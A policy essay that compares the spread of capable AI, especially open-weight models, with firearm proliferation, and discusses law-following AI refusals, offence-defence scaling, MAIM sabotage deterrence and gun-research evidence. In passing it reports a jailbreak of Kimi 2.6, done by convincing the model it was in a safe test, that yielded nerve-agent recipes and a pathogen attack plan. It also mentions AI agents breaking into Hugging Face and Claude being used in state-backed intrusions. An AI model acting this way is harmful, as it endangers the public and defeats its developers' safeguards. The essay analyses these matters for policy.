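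*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) traces the proposal to the law of agency, under which people who act for others must still obey the law themselves. An employee who commits fraud for her boss is guilty of fraud, which makes it harder for him to delegate crimes. Soldiers are in a similar position. In a 2024 dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor imagined a president ordering a Navy commando unit to assassinate a rival. Lawfare explains that the commandos would have a legal duty to refuse even if the president were immune from prosecution. Goldsmith considers the threat of punishing subordinates a very powerful check. Nobody can jail an AI, so its refusal would have to come from its training.

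A model trained to refuse certain orders has some advantages over a human soldier, since it has no salary to lose and no family for a dictator to threaten. But copies of the same model will mostly respond alike, whereas soldiers each judge an order for themselves. If someone finds wording that gets one copy to obey, it will probably work on the rest. An enemy who discovered what makes the model refuse might also be able to trigger that refusal and stop an army in the middle of a battle.

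The model may not know what it is taking part in either. Police in Leipzig could see that the marchers were peaceful, but an agent that plans vehicle routes might receive only coordinates and a deadline. Anthropic acknowledges in its guidance for Claude that the model typically cannot verify what people tell it about themselves, and that they may split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. A government could do this more easily than a private user, because it could give each piece to a different agent and keep the other pieces classified.

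### Who decides what is unlawful

Human soldiers do not settle every legal question before obeying. American military law presumes that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. An AI could follow the same rule, refusing in clear cases and passing doubtful ones to a person. This would block an order to assassinate a rival, but not an order that the government's own lawyers had approved. In 2002 the Justice Department advised the CIA that waterboarding was legal, and it withdrew the main opinion two years later. A model trained to accept the department's advice would have followed it until then.

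Some oppressive orders are lawful, so an AI that refused only unlawful orders would still compile the dossiers of purchased data that worried Amodei. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) observes that acts that are harmless when a human does them may do great damage at the speed and scale of AI, and that legal concepts such as intent do not fit machines easily.

A developer can train for a broader refusal. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values Anthropic wants its models to have. Askell and colleagues argue that illegitimate seizures of power have needed many people's cooperation, and they want Claude's refusal to replace the refusals those people could have made. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, quotes the constitution's comparison of Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful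 protesters, and notes that Claude is meant to refuse even Anthropic. To judge legitimacy, Claude is meant to consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, remains accountable and acts openly. This would catch more than a legal test, but reasonable people disagree far more often about what is legitimate than about what is a crime.

The strongest objection is that whoever writes the constitution and trains the model on it gains power over every government that uses the model. Another article in Lawfare questions Anthropic's authority to issue a constitution, since real ones limit rulers to protect the ruled. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* calls the document an alignment tool that creates no legal liability, so a citizen could not sue if the company changed it. Zvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is far too early to make the text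 hard to amend. That is sensible for a draft, but as long as Anthropic can easily amend the text, a promise that Claude will refuse Anthropic depends on the company's restraint. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models and may not cover the specialised ones that an army would use.

Taking the training away from the developer does not solve the problem. A government that holds a model's weights can remove its refusals by fine-tuning it, as anyone can with a downloaded model. If the government can do this without the developer, the refusals do not constrain it. But if only the developer can change what the model refuses, the developer decides which orders the state's forces will carry out, which is what Thompson and Smith object to.

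Dividing control of military and police AI would help. Congress could list the orders the AI must refuse and leave disputed cases to the courts. The developer would train the model, an inspector independent of both the developer and the president would test it, and any change to the weights would need the inspector's approval. This would work only if the inspector could find hidden loyalties that current tests can miss, and if officials did not secretly install a different model. It would also need a statute, because after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the government could designate a developer a supply-chain risk for training in such refusals on its own initiative.

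## Offence, defence and deterrence when many people hold capable AI

Citizens with capable AI could use it against one another as well as against an oppressive government. Supporters of gun ownership have long answered the same worry about guns with an argument that Robert Heinlein put into a 1942 novel: "An armed society is a polite society." This is an argument from deterrence, in which a potential attacker holds back because he expects an unacceptable response, such as being shot. Applied to AI, it implies that wide access makes people safer, since anyone who attacks with an AI will face victims who have one too.

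### What deterrence needs

MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that gives its author's own view, lists seven conditions for one state to deter another. Among them, the defender must be able to detect the forbidden act and be able and willing to respond, the response must cost the attacker more than he gains, and the attacker must care about costs at all. For private citizens, these conditions suggest four simpler ones:

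1. The attacker fears retaliation.
2. Somebody can trace the attack to him.
3. The victims, or people acting for them, survive and can respond.
4. The harm is limited in scale.

Deterrence can work without the last condition, but it will sometimes fail, so people can rely on it only if they can tolerate the failures.

| | Attacker fears retaliation | Attack is traceable | Victims can respond | Harm is limited |
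|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handgun | Usually | Often | Sometimes, and police can | Yes |
| Cyberattack | Seldom, if he is abroad | Often slowly | Usually | Usually, but some malware spreads |
| Fraud | Seldom | With difficulty | Yes, once they notice | For each victim, though there may be thousands |
| Engineered pathogen | A state may, but some individuals do not | Perhaps after years | Survivors can, but not in kind | No |

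Handguns come closest to meeting all four conditions. A gunman has to be near his victim, where people may see him, and American police solve a little over half of murders. A victim taken by surprise may have no chance to shoot back, but bystanders and police do. The deadliest American shooting with handguns alone, at Virginia Tech in 2007, killed 32 people. The gunman then killed himself, so fear of retaliation was no use against him, but there was a limit to how many people he could kill before somebody stopped him. Meeting the conditions only makes deterrence possible, and whether privately owned guns reduce crime is a question for statistical research.

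Cyberattacks are hard to deter because they are hard to trace. Attackers work through other people's computers, so a victim who hits back may hit a bystander. In 2017 Russian military hackers attacked Ukraine with a program called NotPetya, which spread to companies around the world and caused about $10 billion in damage. The American and British governments took more than seven months to blame Russia publicly. Even OpenAI took about a week to work out that its own agents had probably broken into Hugging Face.

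AI in the hands of ordinary people deters attackers mostly by making them expect to fail, which the MIRI essay calls deterrence by denial. An armed householder also offers deterrence by punishment, where the attacker expects to suffer for it. If someone clones a man's voice and rings his mother for money, her own AI could warn her that the call is fake. That would help her a great deal, but the thief would risk only a wasted call. Fraud victims often don't know there has been an attack until the money has gone, and the thief may be in another country, which makes it hard for them to punish him.

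Engineered pathogens fail nearly every test for deterrence. After somebody posted anthrax to American journalists and senators in 2001, killing five people, the FBI took until 2008 to name a suspect, a government scientist who had just killed himself. Anthrax does not spread from person to person, so that attack had a natural end, but an attack with a contagious pathogen might not. The victims also could not respond in kind, because a disease cannot be aimed at one person. Citizens who all have the same dangerous capability therefore cannot necessarily use it to deter one another.

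### How the balance shifts as both sides invest more

Where retaliation is a weak threat, safety depends on stopping attacks, and therefore on the offence–defence balance. Open weights would strengthen both attackers and defenders, so knowing which side has the advantage today is not enough. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked how the balance changes when both sides invest more.

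Their simplest example is a wall along a border. A defender who can afford only half the wall gets little protection, because the attacker goes round it, much as Germany went round France's Maginot Line in 1940. Paying for the other half much more than doubles the protection.

Software has gaps of the same kind. A zero day is a flaw that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose a program has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them, and the defender finds and repairs D. If the two search independently, each flaw the attacker finds has a chance of (N − D)/N of still being open. On average the attacker ends up with:

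zero days = A × (N − D) / N

If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds ten, the attacker can expect nine zero days, since the two lists barely overlap. That number rises to 25 if each side finds 50, then falls to nine if each finds 90 and to zero if each finds all 100. The attacker also has to find more flaws as the defender repairs more. To expect one that still works, an attacker needs to find only two flaws when the defender has repaired 50, but all 100 when the defender has repaired 99.

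Garfinkel and Dafoe call this "offensive-then-defensive scaling", and they get the same result from a model of armies fighting along a front. It appears when four things are true:

- Full protection at any one point stops an attack there.
- With enough money, the defender can fully protect every point.
- Before that stage, the attacker can find points that are badly covered.
- The whole attack fails if it fails everywhere, but does real damage if it gets through anywhere.

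Missile defence probably fails the second of these, because interceptors interfere with one another long before they fill the sky. Suppose each interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of destroying its missile. On average, one missile gets through if each side fires ten, and ten get through if each side fires 100, so more investment on both sides means more hits. Swarms of defensive drones might do better, since drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe are unsure.

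They thought AI that finds software flaws could at first help either attackers or defenders. More searching helps attackers while defenders are still missing most flaws. But automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders because they only have to find the flaws that attackers find. In the long run, defenders should win if their tools find most flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones.

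The model treats everyone who wants a flaw repaired as one defender, so its prediction is too optimistic for many victims. A software company can publish a repair that a small hospital may not install until the next year, and an attacker can use the repair to learn where the flaw was. AI could therefore make the best-run companies almost impossible to break into while making organisations that are slow to update more vulnerable.

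Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to later work, but their four conditions suggest that defenders would fare badly against them. Even a good vaccine protects some people only partly. Full coverage would mean protecting almost everyone against almost every pathogen that somebody might build. There is no known list of those pathogens, whereas the flaws in a fixed piece of software can, at least in principle, be listed and worked through.

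### A calculation with invented figures

The expected harm from giving many people a dangerous capability is the product of five numbers:

holders × share intending mass harm × chance of success × share not stopped by defence × harm per success

All the figures below are invented. They show how the numbers interact and are not estimates of any real risk.

| | Invented figure |
|---|---|
| People who hold the model | 10 million |
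| Share who intend mass harm in a given year | 1 in a million |
| Chance that an attempt would succeed if nobody tried to stop it | 10 per cent |
| Share of those attacks that defence does not stop | 20 per cent |
| Expected successful attacks a year | 0.2 |

Suppose ten people attempt an attack in a year, one of them would succeed on average if nobody intervened, and defence stops four in five of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. The chance of at least one success that year is then about 18 per cent.

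Now suppose each success kills 50 people, as a terrible shooting might. The expected toll is then ten deaths a year. If the same model also saved 1,000 lives a year by improving medical care, most people would think releasing it was well worth it, and they could judge this with only rough figures.

If a successful attack kills ten million people, the expected toll is two million a year. Better defence can no longer offset that so easily. Raising the share of attacks stopped from 80 to 99 per cent cuts the toll by a factor of 20 but still leaves 100,000 deaths a year. To reduce deaths to 1,000, the number of lives the model saves, defenders would have to stop all but one in 10,000 of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. Nobody can test a defence to that standard against attacks that have never happened.

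The harder case is one in which nobody knows how large the harm could be because nothing obvious limits it. Suppose four in five outbreaks of a released pathogen kill 1,000 people, but one in five kills at least 10,000, one in five of those kills at least 100,000, and so on up to a billion. The average is about 114,000 deaths, and more than half of that comes from the one outbreak in 15,625 that kills a billion people. A government that had seen a dozen tolerable outbreaks could therefore still badly underestimate the risk.

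When the possible harm is bounded, a government can also learn from the first disaster and tighten the rules. That may come too late if the harm is unbounded, and the government cannot withdraw model weights that are already public.

The formula shows what each policy could change. Deterrence reduces the share of people who try, but the invented figure of one in a million is close to the share that Bostrom suspects nobody can deter. Restricting release reduces the number of holders. With ten times as many holders and the same share of would-be killers, the chance of at least one success a year rises from 18 to 87 per cent. Removing dangerous knowledge from a model before release lowers the chance of success, and vaccines or better-maintained software help at the last two stages.

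Improving one of these factors can also worsen another. *The Open-Weight Paradox* warns that tight restrictions push people towards smuggled chips and foreign providers, where nobody audits what they do. Fewer people would then hold a model, but the authorities would catch fewer of the dangerous users. A fair comparison would also subtract attacks people would have carried out without AI.

### Whether AI is the best defence against AI

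Ben Thompson thinks wide access to capable AI raises the share of attacks that defenders stop by enough to outweigh its other effects. He writes in Stratechery that "in a world of AI proliferation, the best defense against AI will be AI", and concludes that open source is ultimately safer. He assumes that too many organisations have a reason to build powerful models for a few responsible stewards ever to keep the technology to themselves.

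That starting point has held up well. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the July 2026 campaign for open weights to the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that came close to American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost. But Thompson's argument doesn't fully support his conclusion. AI may well be the best defence, but defenders could still get it from a hosted service that blocks attackers. He needs to show that open release helps defenders more than attackers.

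The technology companies' joint letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argues for this step by saying that defenders need models about as capable as the attackers' to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. It adds that many independent teams can examine an open model and repair what they find, whereas a handful of closed models are single points of failure that outsiders cannot inspect. The letter concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) also argues that open-weight systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones.

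Dario Amodei replied on 27 July in a post published by Anthropic. He agreed with much of the letter, including its points on competition and customers' control, and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But he rejected the assumption that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gave the example of biology, where a sufficiently capable model might let someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon. Defending against it would take years even in the best case, he argued, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to produce Covid-19 vaccines.

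The history of those vaccines supports him, and it also shows why better AI might not help defenders much. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. American regulators authorised the first Covid vaccine that December, and billions of people were still waiting for a dose a year later. Trials, manufacturing and delivery took up the time. Defenders would still have to complete these steps with a more capable model, while an attacker does not need safety trials.

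But some defences work against diseases nobody has seen yet. Companies can screen DNA orders, hospitals can stockpile good masks, and builders can improve ventilation. The attacker also has to do skilled laboratory work, which a model can explain but not perform. Amodei's claim is strongest if AI removes that obstacle before governments pay for the defences.

It is still unclear how near that point is. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* notes that Anthropic could not rule out that one of its models would significantly help people with only basic technical training to obtain and use such weapons. This is a weaker claim than finding that the model would. CBS News describes a test in which the security firm Mindgard took a week to get round the safeguards on Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model, by convincing it that it was running in a safe testing environment. Kimi then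 produced recipes for nerve agents and, when asked to suggest a use for its new freedom, offered a plan for an attack with AI-designed pathogens. The test showed that Kimi's safeguards could be bypassed, but it gave very little evidence of whether the plan would have worked.

Attackers and defenders are more evenly matched in computer security. In August 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The average cost was about 150 dollars a task. Three months later Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude against about 30 organisations, with the model doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Only a few of the attempted intrusions succeeded.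 Since then the UK AI Security Institute's simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra have shown that AI's ability to carry out attacks is still rising quickly.

The evidence shows that both sides of Garfinkel and Dafoe's equation are growing fast, which fits their short-run prediction of an uncertain balance. It doesn't show which side gains more, because the contest had no attackers racing the defenders and Anthropic could see only attacks that used its own model.

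The delay before open models catch up may matter as much as the balance between offence and defence. In cybersecurity that delay is only a few months, according to UK AI Security Institute research cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. Defenders with early access to a frontier model therefore have that long to find and fix flaws before anyone can look for them with a downloaded model. This favours large companies with good security teams. Smaller organisations may depend on open models because they cannot get the best hosted ones or because those models' safeguards block legitimate defensive work.

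Both sides have money at stake. The Decoder reports that critics accuse Anthropic of talking down open models to protect itself from cheaper competition. But Amodei opposed a ban on American businesses using Chinese models, the measure that would most obviously have protected Anthropic. He argued that dangerous people are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He admits that this would work only if it were global and included China.

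Testing is the right way to settle whether a model helps attackers more than defenders, but it will measure the help to attackers better. A laboratory can find out whether a model helps a novice to grow a virus, but it is much harder to predict how many hospitals will use the model to protect themselves. A fair rule would probably have to set a lower threshold for withholding a model that gives real help with pathogens than for withholding one that is merely good at finding software flaws.

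### Deterrence by sabotage between states

Deterrence has a better chance of working between governments. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a version of it for AI in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. Their proposal concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The fear behind it, as Wildeford summarises it in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, is that the first country to build such a system could use it to improve its weapons, cyber operations and next AI until not even a nuclear-armed rival could resist.

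Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival achieve dominance, and that because each side knows this, neither should make a bid for dominance. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The threats escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. To keep the arrangement stable, they suggest that the rivals communicate, learn to tell dangerous projects from ordinary services, and build data centres far from cities.

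A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, which everybody would notice. Under MAIM, a state strikes before any attack, when it believes that a rival is getting close, so it has to know what is going on inside the rival's laboratories.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) doubts that states can observe their rivals' AI progress well enough for deterrence to work. Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms, as when the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised officials in Washington with its R1 model in January 2025. If American intelligence mistook a stockpile of chips for a superintelligence project, the United States might attack a cloud computing service. If it missed a real breakthrough, the United States would respond too late. Each side would also have a reason to strike first, because it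 would know that the other might attack on suspicion alone.

The MIRI essay adds that there is no clear line to cross. Hendrycks has suggested one, a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, but companies approach that point in small steps, none of which looks serious enough to justify a war. Sabotage may also only delay a project. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected about 11 per cent of those it could have reached, and developers whose training run is disrupted can resume from an earlier saved version. In war games the essay's author joined, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both but stopped neither. The essay favours an earlier line, at chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, which are easier to see.

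In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend MAIM against its critics. They argue that states are likely to threaten sabotage anyway, so the useful question is how to make those threats more stable. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats MAIM as a policy that governments could simply decline, but it doesn't solve the problem of finding out what is happening inside a rival's laboratory.

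States can do better when attack has a large advantage than when it has a moderate one. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence is much easier, and worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they then pay for large armies and still fight large wars. When attack is far easier, wars are likely but tend to be short and less costly. That last result assumes that a war ends when one side wins, whereas a pandemic released as a weapon would not end when the attacker got what he wanted.

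Even if MAIM worked between the United States and China, it would not work between private citizens. States are few, and their largest AI projects need enormous buildings that satellites can photograph. Someone with a downloaded model and a rented laboratory has no comparable facility to watch or attack, and destroying their computer leaves every other copy of the weights intact. Governments also have cities, armies and their own survival to lose, while the people most likely to attempt mass murder may not care whether they survive.

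Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have the advantage in biology and against infrastructure such as power grids. For terrorists and other rogue actors, they want to limit access to dangerous capabilities instead of relying on deterrence. Somebody has to enforce those limits, and it could hardly be private citizens. If citizens were entitled to sabotage any computer they thought dangerous, each would have a reason to strike before the others did, which is the condition Hobbes wanted a sovereign to end.

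## What research on the spread of firearms implies

American economists have been testing Heinlein's claim about armed societies, at least as it applies to guns, for three decades. Most of their work concerns right-to-carry laws, which require officials to issue a concealed-handgun permit to any adult who meets fixed conditions, such as having no criminal record. States passed these laws in different years, so researchers can compare crime in states with and without them.

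### Whether concealed handguns deter crime

Lott and Mustard (1997), in *Crime, Deterrence, and Right-to-Carry Concealed Handguns*, made the best-known case for deterrence. Using county crime figures from 1977 to 1992, they estimated that if the states without right-to-carry laws had passed them in 1992, there would have been about 1,500 fewer murders and more than 60,000 fewer aggravated assaults a year. They argued that because a mugger cannot see who has a concealed gun, people who carry one also protect those who do not.

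In their 1996 working paper, Lott and Mustard estimated that right-to-carry laws reduced murders by 8.5 per cent and increased property crime by 2.7 per cent. They suggested that criminals had switched to thefts where they would not meet the victim. But property crime fell when they used state data instead of county data, which undercuts that explanation. Only ten states passed the laws during the period studied, and the crack cocaine epidemic was driving up violent crime in those years.

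A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed this literature in *Firearms and Violence* (2005) and found no credible evidence that the laws either raised or lowered violent crime. Seemingly minor changes to the statistical models changed the results, the results did not hold up when researchers added more recent years, and the estimates were imprecise. One of the 16 members, the political scientist James Q. Wilson, dissented because he thought the evidence showed that murders fell.

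*Right-to-Carry Laws and Violent Crime* (Donohue, Aneja and Weber, 2017), a working paper that became a journal article in 2019, used 14 more years of data. It compared each of 33 states that adopted a right-to-carry law between 1981 and 2007 with a "synthetic control", a weighted average of other states whose crime rates had followed the same path before the law. After ten years, violent crime was 13 to 15 per cent higher in the states with right-to-carry laws than in their synthetic controls. Murder and property crime were also higher, but not by a statistically significant amount.

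The apparent effect of the laws depends heavily on how states are compared. Donohue and colleagues note that between 1977 and 2014 the raw violent crime rate fell by 42.3 per cent in states that resisted the laws and by only 4.3 per cent in states that adopted them. Controlling only for fixed differences between states and between years cuts that gap roughly in half.

Later studies have mostly agreed with Donohue. RAND, a research institute that grades the evidence on gun policies, had called the evidence of harm from right-to-carry laws "limited". *Why Does Right-to-Carry Cause Violent Crime to Increase?* (Donohue, Cai and colleagues, 2022, revised 2023) reports that in 2023 RAND raised its rating to "supportive", its highest, for the finding that the laws increase homicides. Only three of the 18 policies that RAND examined had evidence that strong for any effect. Donohue has a stake in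 this literature, since he wrote some of it and has been an expert witness in gun litigation, and a few researchers still defend Lott and Mustard's conclusion. But the best current reading of the evidence is that more concealed carrying leads to more violence.

Hidden protection can still deter crime. The same paper cites a study of Lojack, a concealed radio tracker for stolen cars. Lojack reduced car theft where it came on sale and seems to have protected even owners who had not bought it. Unlike a stolen handgun, a tracker cannot help a thief rob anyone. AI tools that only defend, such as a filter for fraudulent calls, are like the tracker, while a general-purpose model is like the handgun in that criminals can use it too.

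Data may not settle the argument about open weights soon. Economists studying the gun law had dozens of states to compare, a known date when the law changed in each, and decades of police records, yet they still took about 25 years to mostly agree on whether its effect was good or bad.

### One elasticity worked through

Right-to-carry laws change where people take their guns. In *The social costs of gun ownership*, Cook and Ludwig (2006) asked the more basic question of what happens when more households have guns. Most American states do not register guns, so the two estimated ownership from the share of suicides that involved a gun. They tracked this share in the 200 largest counties from 1980 to 1999 and compared it with homicide rates a year later.

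They found an elasticity of between +0.1 and +0.3, meaning that homicides rise by 0.1 to 0.3 per cent when the number of households with handguns rises by 1 per cent. A county of a million people, living two to a household, has 500,000 households. If 20 per cent of them own a handgun, that makes 100,000 households with handguns, and another 10,000 buying one would raise that number by 10 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.1, homicides would then rise by 1 per cent, so a county with 100 homicides a year would have 101.

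Cook and Ludwig's general formula is:

extra homicides per extra household = e × h × n / g

Here e is the elasticity, h is the number of homicides per person, n is the number of people in a household, and g is the share of households with a handgun. The result varies a good deal from place to place:

| Homicides per 100,000 people | Households with a handgun | Elasticity | Extra homicides a year per 10,000 extra households |
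|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 20% | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 10% | 0.1 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 30% | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The association could instead arise because people buy guns when they are afraid of crime. Cook and Ludwig tried to allow for this by using the previous year's gun figures and adjusting for burglary and robbery. They also checked whether gun ownership predicted deaths from falls and car crashes, and as expected, it did not. But when they allowed each county its own long-term trend, the estimates were about half as large and no longer quite statistically significant.

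*The social costs of gun ownership: Spurious regression and unfounded public policy advocacy* goes further, attributing the whole result to the "ratio fallacy", in which dividing figures by population creates a relationship that the underlying numbers do not have. In a 2019 reply to a later critique, Cook and Ludwig defended their stand-in as the best available but acknowledged that it works only in places with enough suicides to give a stable figure. The elasticity is therefore a reasonable estimate but is not firmly established.

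Nobody could fill in this formula for AI today. A developer can count a model's downloads, but one enthusiast may download it 20 times, and a company may serve thousands of customers from a single copy. There is also no AI equivalent of the homicide rate, because police do not record whether a fraudster or hacker used a model. The formula also implies that each new gun does less harm where guns are already common, but this follows from the kind of equation Cook and Ludwig chose, so it is not evidence that the ten-millionth person to download a model matters less than the first.

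### Who the additional holders are

Most gun owners never hurt anybody, so the harm from wider ownership depends on who acquires the extra guns and who lives near them. In 2022, David Studdert and colleagues published the largest study of homicide risk among people who live with handgun owners. They followed 17.6 million Californian adults who did not own handguns, some of whom began living with somebody who did. Over about 12 years, 2,293 of them died by homicide. Adults living with a handgun owner were 2.3 times as likely to die by homicide as those living with non-owners, and about seven times as likely to be shot dead at home by a spouse or partner. Women made up 84 per cent of the victims of such shootings.

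The absolute risk was small, and the households may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. A man who buys a handgun may already be more violent than his neighbour, or may have more dangerous enemies. Even so, the study is some evidence against the idea that a gun protects the whole household, since household members who did not own one were more likely to be killed.

Cook and Ludwig found signs that a different group, teenagers aged 15 to 19, was at risk. Homicides in this group were strongly associated with gun ownership in the victims' state, although young criminals mostly get their guns second-hand, outside licensed shops. This suggests that many of the victims were killed with guns that had passed from lawful owners to other people. Both findings can be true, because killings by partners are a small part of all homicides.

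This probably carries over to AI, and it makes average rates of misuse a poor guide to policy. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer first gives a model to a million employees of hospitals and universities, and two of them try to do serious harm with it. The developer then opens the model to another million people without checking who they are, and 20 of them try. The average is 11 attempts per million people, but dropping the checks added 20. Publishing the weights gives access to everyone who was not already a customer, including people the developer had banned.

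Developers could measure this for hosted models. Each time a company widens access, it could publish the number of new users and how many of them are confirmed serious misusers, and let outside researchers compare these figures with those for earlier users. It would have to use the same detection methods for both groups, since closer monitoring will find more misusers. For downloaded models, developers have no list of users.

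### What access adds to an intention

Criminologists have long observed that whether a victim dies depends on the attacker's weapon as well as the attacker's intent. Blocher and Buccafusco call this the "instrumentality effect" in *Technologies of Violence*, and cite research showing that robberies with a gun are three times as likely to end in death as robberies with a knife, and that attacks with a .38 calibre gun are more than twice as deadly as attacks with a .22. Robbers who choose guns may be more willing to kill than those who choose knives, but a difference in intent is a less convincing explanation for the gap between calibres.

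Cook and Ludwig's results fit this account. More guns were associated with more gun homicides but not with more assaults or other crimes, as one would expect if the number of fights stayed about the same but more of them were fatal.

Guns do some of their harm by letting people act quickly on an impulse. Blocher and Buccafusco cite interviews with 153 young people who had survived a nearly fatal suicide attempt. About a quarter said that less than five minutes had passed between the decision and the attempt, and 71 per cent said less than an hour. Keeping a gun out of reach for an evening can save such a person's life. A short delay would not help much against somebody building a pathogen, who has to keep the same intention for months. Access to capable AI matters in that case because it supplies skill. For quicker offences, such as threatening a former partner with faked pictures, a delay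 might help as it does with guns.

The National Research Council said the key question in restricting guns is substitution, meaning whether a criminal who cannot get one weapon could do as much harm with another. The same question defines uplift for AI. A randomised trial can answer part of it by giving one group a model and the other group only the means they would otherwise have used.

Hong and colleagues reported such a trial in 2026. They assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either AI models or the internet alone on tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

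The trial had too few successes to detect even a large effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about nine percentage points worse with AI to about six points better, and six points would nearly double a novice's chance of success. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI had not turned most beginners into competent virologists by the summer of 2025, but not that AI made no difference.

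The trial also used models from mid-2025, and developers have released several generations since. A trial with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling, from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as took part. Researchers would have to repeat it whenever models improved substantially. They would also need to test people with biology degrees, who may be closer to those most likely to attempt an attack and might gain more from good advice than complete beginners would.

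### From lawful to unlawful hands

A criminal who cannot pass a background check can steal a gun from someone who did. In a 2015 survey, Americans who carried guns outside the home had them stolen at a rate of more than 1 per cent a year. Donohue and colleagues combine that rate with the number of permit holders, about 16 million, to estimate that right-to-carry laws put some 100,000 guns a year into criminals' hands. The figure is rough because the survey was small for this purpose and the researchers had to guess how many of the thefts happened away from home.

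The later paper tests the idea more directly, using data from 65 large American cities. Donohue and colleagues found that right-to-carry laws raised gun theft by about 50 per cent and violent crime by 20 per cent. Police also solved about 9 per cent fewer violent crimes, perhaps because stolen guns and accidental shootings took up their time. Together, the rise in gun theft and the fall in solved crimes could explain at least 30 per cent of the increase in violent crime. If so, permit holders can make a city more dangerous without committing any crimes themselves.

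Besides stealing guns, people can get round a check by relying on someone who can pass it. The police chief of Milwaukee has described gangs in which members with clean records get permits and hold the guns for members who can't get them. Officers stopped one Wisconsin permit holder three times as he carried guns away from crime scenes before they charged him.

Leakage matters for AI mainly where access is restricted. Published weights cannot leak, because anybody may have them. But more than 100 American institutions regained access to Mythos in the summer of 2026, and each had employees with passwords. Suppose each institution had a 1 per cent chance a year of letting an unauthorised person in, which is about the rate at which people who carry guns have them stolen. The chance of at least one leak that year would then be 63 per cent. A front company with a clean record could also do what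 the permit holders in Milwaukee do.

How bad a leak is depends on what is stolen. A developer that notices a stolen account can close it within minutes, whereas police may never find a stolen gun. Stolen model weights are worse than either. A gun owner eventually notices that his gun is missing, but a company still has its weights after someone copies them and may not know about the theft.

Developers could measure leakage by counting stolen logins on criminal markets, creating decoy accounts and watching for attempts to use them, and publishing how many banned accounts belonged to customers who had passed their checks. They now publish selected cases instead, such as Anthropic's 2026 disclosure about Claude and biological weapons. After that disclosure, CBS News reports, the company said it had strengthened its safeguards.

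Such reports show that some people try to misuse models, but not how many, how far they got, or whether a search engine would have served them as well. A rise in reported cases could mean more misuse or better detection. Gun researchers can check official counts against surveys of owners. The FBI received reports of more than 237,000 stolen guns in 2016, while the best survey of gun owners suggested about 380,000 thefts a year, so researchers know that many owners do not report thefts. They cannot survey the victims of AI misuse in the same way, because most would not know that a model was involved. And since nobody but the user sees what happens on a private copy of an open model, a shortage of reports about open models is not evidence that people misuse them less.

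### Guns and models across borders

A state's gun laws also affect its neighbours. The economist Brian Knight showed this in 2013 using records of guns that police had recovered and federal agents had traced to the place of first sale. Guns tended to move from states with weak laws to states with strict ones, mostly between nearby states. Criminals were also more likely to have guns in states whose neighbours had weak laws.

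The same year, Arindrajit Dube, Oeindrila Dube and Omar García-Ponce studied killings in Mexico after the US ban on assault weapons expired in 2004. Shops in Texas, Arizona and New Mexico could then sell the weapons, but California kept its own ban. Killings rose more in Mexican municipalities near the first three states than in those near California. The researchers estimated at least 238 extra deaths a year. The increase was largest in drug-trafficking areas where local elections had become competitive. The researchers thought this competition had upset old arrangements between politicians and cartels, so people there already had a reason to fight when more guns became available.

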